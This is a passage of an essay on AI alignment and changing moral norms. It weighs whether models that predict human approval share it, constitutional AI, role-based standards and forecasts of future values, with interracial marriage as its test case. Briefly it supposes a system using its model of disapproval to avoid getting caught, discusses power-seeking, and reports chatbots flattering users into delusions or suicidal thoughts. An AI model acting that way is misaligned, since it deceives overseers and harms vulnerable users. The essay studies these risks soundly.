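Delphi only gave verdicts. A system that takes actions could predict every human verdict correctly and still not act on any of them. Yudkowsky wrote in reply to Barnett that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligent system to predict what people would approve of, and that the hard part was getting the system to pursue those things. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes gives a human example. People who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction do not adopt that "aim" and suddenly abhor contraceptives.

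Another critic compared asking GPT-4 what is good with dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. A short program could place that call, but nobody would say it had solved part of the alignment problem. Others replied that a stranger on the phone would lack the context and think too slowly, whereas developers could build a language model directly into a system. That is a fair answer to the comparison, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's point that a system with an excellent model of human disapproval could use it either to avoid doing wrong or to avoid getting caught.

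The sceptics also need evidence for their claims. One participant in the discussion asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Developers can change models' behaviour through training, which may be evidence that they can influence models' aims. Another participant accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, but doubted that this would last when developers made them much more powerful. Good behaviour in ordinary conversations can't settle whether much more powerful models would still care.

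Flattery is a more familiar case of knowing a norm without following it. Heylighen observes that people select AI systems that please their users, and that chatbots have encouraged delusions or suicidal thoughts in some users. The same chatbot might well condemn this behavior if someone described a stranger doing it.

Heylighen distinguishes the "acquired preferences" of language models from the inherent values of living things, which have to keep themselves alive. He finds this reassuring because he thinks a system with no drive to survive has no desire for power. Others believe a system with almost any goal would have reason to seek power, since power helps achieve most goals. Heylighen also says acquired preferences are less persistent than biological values. If he is right, a model might apply a norm in one conversation and drop it in the next.

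### Keeping up when norms change

Suppose an assistant records conversations by default to take notes, and people gradually come to see recording without asking as rude. A system that learns only from text will pick up the new norm once people have written about it and developers have retrained the system. A few angry essays might signal the change early, but they would be a small part of training data that also includes decades of older text in which taking notes was polite.

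Repeated human feedback could work faster, because raters can mark down an answer as soon as their own views have changed. But they will do so only if they see an example that involves recording. Ratings also don't show why a rater's views changed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences can change because people learn or reflect, but also because they adapt to bad conditions. If every employer recorded its staff, people might stop objecting because objecting was useless, and their ratings would look the same as if someone had persuaded them.

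Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that people who rate AI answers mostly judge whether an answer meets a criterion such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than reporting what they personally want. New ratings won't help much if the criterion is out of date.

Written principles make the criteria explicit. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such principles, and developers train it on the revisions. A broad principle like "respect people's privacy" might not need amending after the change in our example, but the model would interpret "privacy" using what it had learned from older text. A narrow one like "ask before recording" would be clearer, but somebody would first have to notice the new norm and add it. People can read and object to published principles much more easily than a million ratings, though the developer can still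 ignore their objections.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, which all stakeholders should help negotiate. Self-driving cars would follow the rules of the road, and general-purpose assistants would behave as good assistants should. On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, and lets the person's values develop without manipulating them. It also respects the values of other people and may refuse to harm those people.

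An assistant can meet several of these standards without forecasting anything. If it doesn't know whether dinner guests mind being recorded, it can ask, which would be polite under both the old norm and the new one. This is an advantage over methods that need an accurate, current picture of what people approve of.

But roles change too. Many American doctors used to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient, and the profession now expects them to disclose it. An AI system trained to be a good doctor by the older standard would have deceived patients with the profession's approval. People therefore have to renegotiate the standards from time to time, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge would take new political and economic institutions. They offer arguments for their proposal but no experiment, so it is unclear how quickly the standards would change.

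Where real negotiation is too slow or expensive, they suggest that systems could follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops a similar idea, in which a system approximates the result of a fair agreement as well as its limited resources allow. But both ideas require predicting what people would agree to, and a language model would base that prediction on text, which has gaps. It would be safer to treat the prediction as a proposal that the dinner guests, and everyone else the assistant might record, could see and reject.

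## Would an accurate forecast tell an AI system what to value?

Even if an AI system had an exact forecast of what people will approve of in sixty years, its developers would still have to decide what the system should do with it.

Marriage between black and white Americans is a good test case because opinion on it almost completely reversed. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that approval rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. In 1958, 94% disapproved and 3% had no opinion, according to Joseph Carroll's *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages* (2007). Gallup has since changed the question's wording, which in 1958 referred to "white and colored people", but that can't account for a 90-point rise.

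### A perfect forecast in 1958

Suppose a black woman and a white man in 1958 ask an AI assistant whether it would be wrong for them to marry. An assistant that followed prevailing opinion would say yes, while one that followed a perfect forecast would say no, because nearly everyone would think it was fine by 2021. Most readers today will prefer the second answer.

Suppose a similar couple asks in 2021, and the assistant has an equally perfect forecast that approval will fall back to 4% by 2084. If the forecast justified the advice in 1958, this one should justify telling the couple not to marry. Hardly anyone who approves of such marriages would accept that. They would conclude that something was about to go badly wrong in America and would want to prevent it.

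Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so accuracy can't explain why the 1958 answer was right. The marriage was acceptable because it wronged nobody, and because race is no reason to stop two adults from marrying. People could give those reasons in 1958 without any forecast. In 1968, the first year for which Gallup has separate figures, 56% of black Americans approved of such marriages, compared with 17% of white Americans. The Supreme Court had struck down the remaining bans in 1967, three decades before Gallup first found a majority in favour. The Court relied on the Constitution's guarantees of equality and liberty, not on a prediction about opinion.

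### From what people will approve of to what is right

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that nobody can work out what an AI system ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because people could be mistaken. The people of 2084 could be mistaken too. Anyone who wants to turn a prediction into a prescription has to add a premise, and the argument then runs as follows:

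1. Most people will one day approve of some practice.
2. People's later views deserve more weight than their present ones.
3. An AI system should therefore treat the practice as acceptable now.

Someone might defend the second step by claiming that later people are better informed, that moral change is generally an improvement, or that future people are entitled to decide. Each claim could be partly true, in which case a forecast would be some evidence about what is right, but not decisive evidence.

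Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that a widely condemned practice is really acceptable. She then learns that most people will approve of it in sixty years. If a future majority is four times as likely to approve of an acceptable practice as of an unacceptable one, her odds should rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. If opinion changes at random, a future majority is equally likely to approve in either case, and she should stay at 10%. How much the forecast should change her view depends on how reliably opinion moves towards better answers, which she couldn't learn from even a perfect record of future opinion.

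### Are later views better informed?

Later generations are sometimes clearly better informed than earlier ones. By 2021 Americans had lived alongside interracial couples for decades, and anyone who had opposed such marriages because they expected terrible consequences could have learned from that. But later generations also lose information. Parents who have never seen a child with polio may find vaccination rules pointless.

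Views can also change without anyone learning anything. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many children they had, how much they drank and how long they had waited. Six of the pairs recurred across sessions spanning up to two weeks. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to these pairs about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors as the sessions went on. Others' answers varied more or less at random, perhaps because they were tired or distracted.

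Neither pattern is a good reason to prefer the later answer. Random changes would mostly cancel out in a national average, so the experiment gives little reason to doubt a shift as large as the one in views on interracial marriage. But a shared habit of simplifying would not cancel out, and a poll can't show whether the public has thought harder or thought less.

### Progress or drift?

Most people see past moral change as progress. They would see it that way even if values had changed at random, as one commenter points out in *Moral progress vs the simple passage of time*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Suppose a society has settled answers to 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and ten randomly chosen answers flip in every generation. On average, this is how many answers each generation would share with today's:

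| Great-grandparents | Grandparents | Parents | Today | Children | Grandchildren | Great-grandchildren |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 82 | 90 | 100 | 90 | 82 | 76 |

Today's generation would see the past as steady progress toward its own answers, which it would consider the right ones. If it could see the future, it would see a steady decline. A commenter on *Future-proof ethics* draws the same conclusion about real history, arguing that people in the past would have regarded our morals as a decline and that we should expect to feel the same about the morals of the future.

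Growing agreement with present values is therefore poor evidence of progress, though there may still have been some. To tell progress from drift, we need a standard that doesn't depend on where values ended up. One proposal, from online debate among alignment researchers, is to ask whether a change benefited people who had been treated badly, in a way that anyone who knew the facts would recognise. The abolition of slavery easily meets this standard. Most defenders of slavery claimed either that enslaved people were better off enslaved, which was false, or that slavery benefited people who mattered more.

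Other changes have no such direction. Few people now see their second cousins every fortnight, and most would go to court over an insult, if they did anything, rather than avenge it themselves. Many of our ancestors would find this cold and cowardly. It's hard to see what fact would settle whether our way is better, though we might call it fairer and more efficient. If history contains both kinds of change, a forecaster can expect people to keep extending decent treatment to those who lack it without assuming that every other trend is an improvement.

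The proposed standard has a weakness because not every defender of slavery was wrong about the facts. Some valued racial hierarchy for its own sake and said they would rather die than live as the equals of black people. Deciding that their loss doesn't count is a moral judgement, surely a correct one, and we can't derive it from any record of opinion.

Opinion might also get steadily worse. The LessWrong commenter expects this wherever what sounds good to say differs from what helps people flourish in the long run. Past improvement does not guarantee further improvement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects the argument that moral progress so far is a reason to expect people to converge on what is good.

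### Do future people's views bind the present?

In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Karnofsky reports a common response to his advice to make ethical decisions that will look good in hindsight: "Who cares how future generations look back on me?" People who respond this way argue that future generations will disagree with us about many things, as we disagree with our ancestors. Karnofsky's standard is how a decision would look after a great deal of moral progress, which is different from how it will look later. Anyone applying this standard has to judge which changes are progress before using a forecast.

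Future people have some claim on us because they will live with the climate, debts and institutions we leave them. This gives us reason to consider their interests and leave them room to make their own choices, but it doesn't mean we should judge a wedding in 2021 by their norms.

The case for giving weight to future values is stronger within a single life. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who holds that a person whose values change should be guided by a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. A 20-year-old who cares nothing about pensions would give some weight to what she expects to care about at 70. But even on this view, her expected future values would count only alongside her past and present ones. The analogy between one life and a society is also loose, because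 the Americans of 2084 will mostly be different people from those of 2021.

### What people would think after reflection

All the forecasts so far concern what people will actually think. Some philosophers and AI researchers care more about what people would think after reflecting under good conditions. In the best-known proposal of this kind, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should start from what humanity would want if we had more knowledge, thought more quickly, had spent more time maturing together and were closer to being "the people we wished we were".

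In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people, but in fact Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve.

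If Fred is about to move in with friends who encourage his hatred, he will probably feel more justified next year than he does now. A forecast of this change would be accurate but a terrible guide to what he would want on reflection.

Yudkowsky uses three ideas to describe how far an extrapolation can be trusted:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would be annoyed both to get a banana and not to get one.
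- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

Extrapolated wishes are coherent when they agree strongly across many people, with little spread or muddle. Coherence is not decided by majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

No survey can directly confirm a claim about extrapolated volition. A survey in 2084 will record the views people hold that year, shaped by ignorance, propaganda and passing moods, rather than the views they would hold under ideal conditions. Researchers can test a small step toward those conditions by giving a random sample of people accurate information and a weekend to discuss it, then measuring how their answers change. But the result would depend partly on who chose the information, and a weekend of discussion reveals little about where years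 of reflection would lead.

Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good future might horrify the judge. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether to abolish slavery if doing so led there.

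The two kinds of claim are easy to confuse. Ghenis argues that the values that matter for alignment are those people would hold after long reflection, free from scarcity, and that the 2024 fall in acceptance of same-sex relations is largely irrelevant to them. But the GSS measures opinion under actual conditions. If every rise in acceptance counts as evidence about reflective values and every fall as noise, no survey could count against the forecast.

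Better conditions might not produce better values either. Gabriel points out that, on David Hume's view of reason, someone can be fully informed and reason perfectly well about how to achieve their aims, yet still want to harm people. Yudkowsky's reference to "the people we wished we were" is meant to help with this, but some people wish they were more ruthless. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two further problems: such a system would be enormously difficult to build, and people's values might not converge. Yudkowsky allowed for the second problem; he wanted the attempt to fail visibly and safely if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate.

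### Studying future values without obeying them

A forecast can be useful even if it has no authority over what people should value. In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher proposes a systematic study of how values could change, and separates how they are likely to change from how they should. The study would be worthwhile even for people who think their present values are correct, because they would want to protect them. The imagined forecast for 2084 would be extremely valuable as a warning.

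Danaher wants to map the directions that values might take, so that people can plan for several of them. He doesn't aim for precise forecasts, which seems sensible given how badly GPT-4o's forecast for 2024 failed. He accepts that predictions about values can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating, but replies that this is true of all studies of the future and is no reason to give them up. That is a fair defence of scholarship, though it's less reassuring when the predictions come from an assistant that millions of people consult.

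Some people already treat predicted values as authoritative. Danaher notes that judges in certain American constitutional cases have wanted to be on the "right side of history". A judge who correctly predicts future opinion still owes the losing side a reason for the ruling other than that prediction.

Gabriel asks how people who disagree about morality could fairly choose principles for AI. He thinks that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into powerful systems would mean imposing it on them. The same applies to someone who claims to know where values are heading. He discusses three fair methods, which would have given the couple in 1958 different results:

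- Developers could use principles that people with different outlooks already share, such as human rights. The United Nations had declared in 1948 that race should not limit the right to marry.
- They could ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who didn't know their own race would have had little reason to accept a ban.
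- They could let people discuss and vote on the principles. With 94% of Americans opposed, the couple would presumably have lost.

Gabriel argues that voting can still give principles a legitimacy that the other two methods can't, because people have actually endorsed them. People in 2084 haven't endorsed anything yet, and they can't correct or dismiss a forecaster who claims to speak for them. Gabriel suggests combining the methods, and wants any process to allow for the possibility of widespread moral error. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality.

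Ghenis also separates prediction from prescription, and says that forecasts should inform democratic deliberation, not replace it. Choosing the conditions for a forecast is already a political act, since assuming abundance and careful debate yields different values from assuming inequality and polarised media. Ghenis therefore recommends publishing the methods and assumptions, checking forecasts against new surveys, and letting people appeal. He also opposes using a forecast to override people's explicit preferences without a democratic mandate. The preprint is not entirely consistent, because it also describes long-term forecasts as "aspirational targets" for AI systems, which gives them a larger role than informing debate.

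The rule against overriding present preferences would also have favored the majority of 1958 over the couple. A forecast might still have helped the majority if it had included the reasons opinion would change. Suppose legislators had learned that people would come to know interracial families and find nothing wrong with them. They could have met such families right away and judged for themselves. If the predicted cause had been a propaganda campaign, they could have ignored the forecast.

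### Four policies

Developers could respond to changing values in at least four ways. The table applies each to the real change after 1958 and to the imagined one after 2021.

| Policy | Couple asking from 1958 onwards | Couple asking from 2021 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the values of the starting year | Always opposes the marriage | Always supports it |
| Follow values as they change | Opposes it until the 1990s | Supports it until the majority turns against it |
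| Act on the forecast | Supports it at once | Opposes it at once |
| Use the forecast only to avoid irreversible choices | Resists making the bans permanent | Resists making the right to marry permanent |

None of the policies gives good answers in both columns. To do that, a system would need a view about the marriage itself, or principles such as equal rights that protect the couple whatever the majority thinks.

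The best case for *keeping to present values* is that people can inspect them and object to them. Nobody has to trust a forecaster, and a system with fixed values can't follow the public into cruelty. The cost is that it may hold people back. Tomašev and colleagues model this with an assistant that keeps a record of its user's values and pulls the user towards that record. Meanwhile the user tries to adapt to changing circumstances. If we leave out chance and the influence of friends, their equations imply that the user's values eventually trail behind those that suit the circumstances by

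*v*(1 + *α*/*λ*)/*w*.

Here *v* is how far the best-suited values move each year, *w* is the share of the gap that the user closes by learning, *α* is the strength of the assistant's pull, and *λ* is how quickly the assistant updates its record. If *v* = 1 and *w* = 0.2, a user without an assistant trails the best-suited values by 5 units. An assistant with *α* = 0.2 and *λ* = 0.1 widens the gap to 15 units. Raising *λ* to 0.5 reduces it to 7. If the assistant never updates its record, the gap grows forever.

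Tomašev and colleagues conclude that adaptive alignment may be preferable. But in their model, circumstances determine which values serve people best, so adapting helps by definition. The model can't show whether a system should follow a society that is becoming more unjust, and they say they make no prescriptive ethical claims.

*Following values as they change* needs no forecast, and it has the advantage that real people hold the values at every step and can correct the system when they change their minds. But developers have to decide which changes to follow. Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should align with a person's earlier preference, the later one, neither or some mixture, and answer that it depends on whether the person has adopted new values or merely wavered. Developers could wait to see whether a change lasts, and ask people for their reasons. But waiting can make a system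 slow to adopt a good change. Gallup found 48% approval of interracial marriage in both 1991 and 1994, so a system that followed the majority would have come to approve of it about thirty years after the Supreme Court struck down the laws against it.

Acting on the forecast would have spared couples those decades of disapproval. This is the appeal of progress alignment, which Qiu and colleagues proposed to keep AI from entrenching present moral errors. The case for acting early is strongest when the forecaster can explain that people will change their minds because they will discover a mistake. But a forecaster who can identify the mistake already has a good enough reason to act without the forecast.

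*Using forecasts only to avoid irreversible choices* requires much less accuracy. Suppose a town could earn $10 million by felling an ancient forest, and there is a 30% chance that its residents in fifty years will value the forest at $100 million. Felling it has an expected cost of $30 million, so the town should wait, as it should for any chance above 10%. If the town could restore the forest for $20 million, the expected cost would be at most $6 million, and it could go ahead. A rough forecast is enough for either decision.

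Yudkowsky supports a similar asymmetry. He would let our distant future selves forbid an action much more easily than require one. If they might place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, he thinks we shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but we probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. This rule is reasonable if those selves are wiser than we are. But if we applied it to an ordinary forecast, the objections of an imagined majority in 2084 could stop a wedding in 2021. The policy should therefore protect future people's options without enforcing their objections to how others live now.

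An AI system also has to consider the harm people suffer while they wait for norms to change. An interracial couple who were 30 in 1958 would have been almost 70 by the time most Americans approved of their marriage, and that approval could not have undone the decades of disapproval before it.
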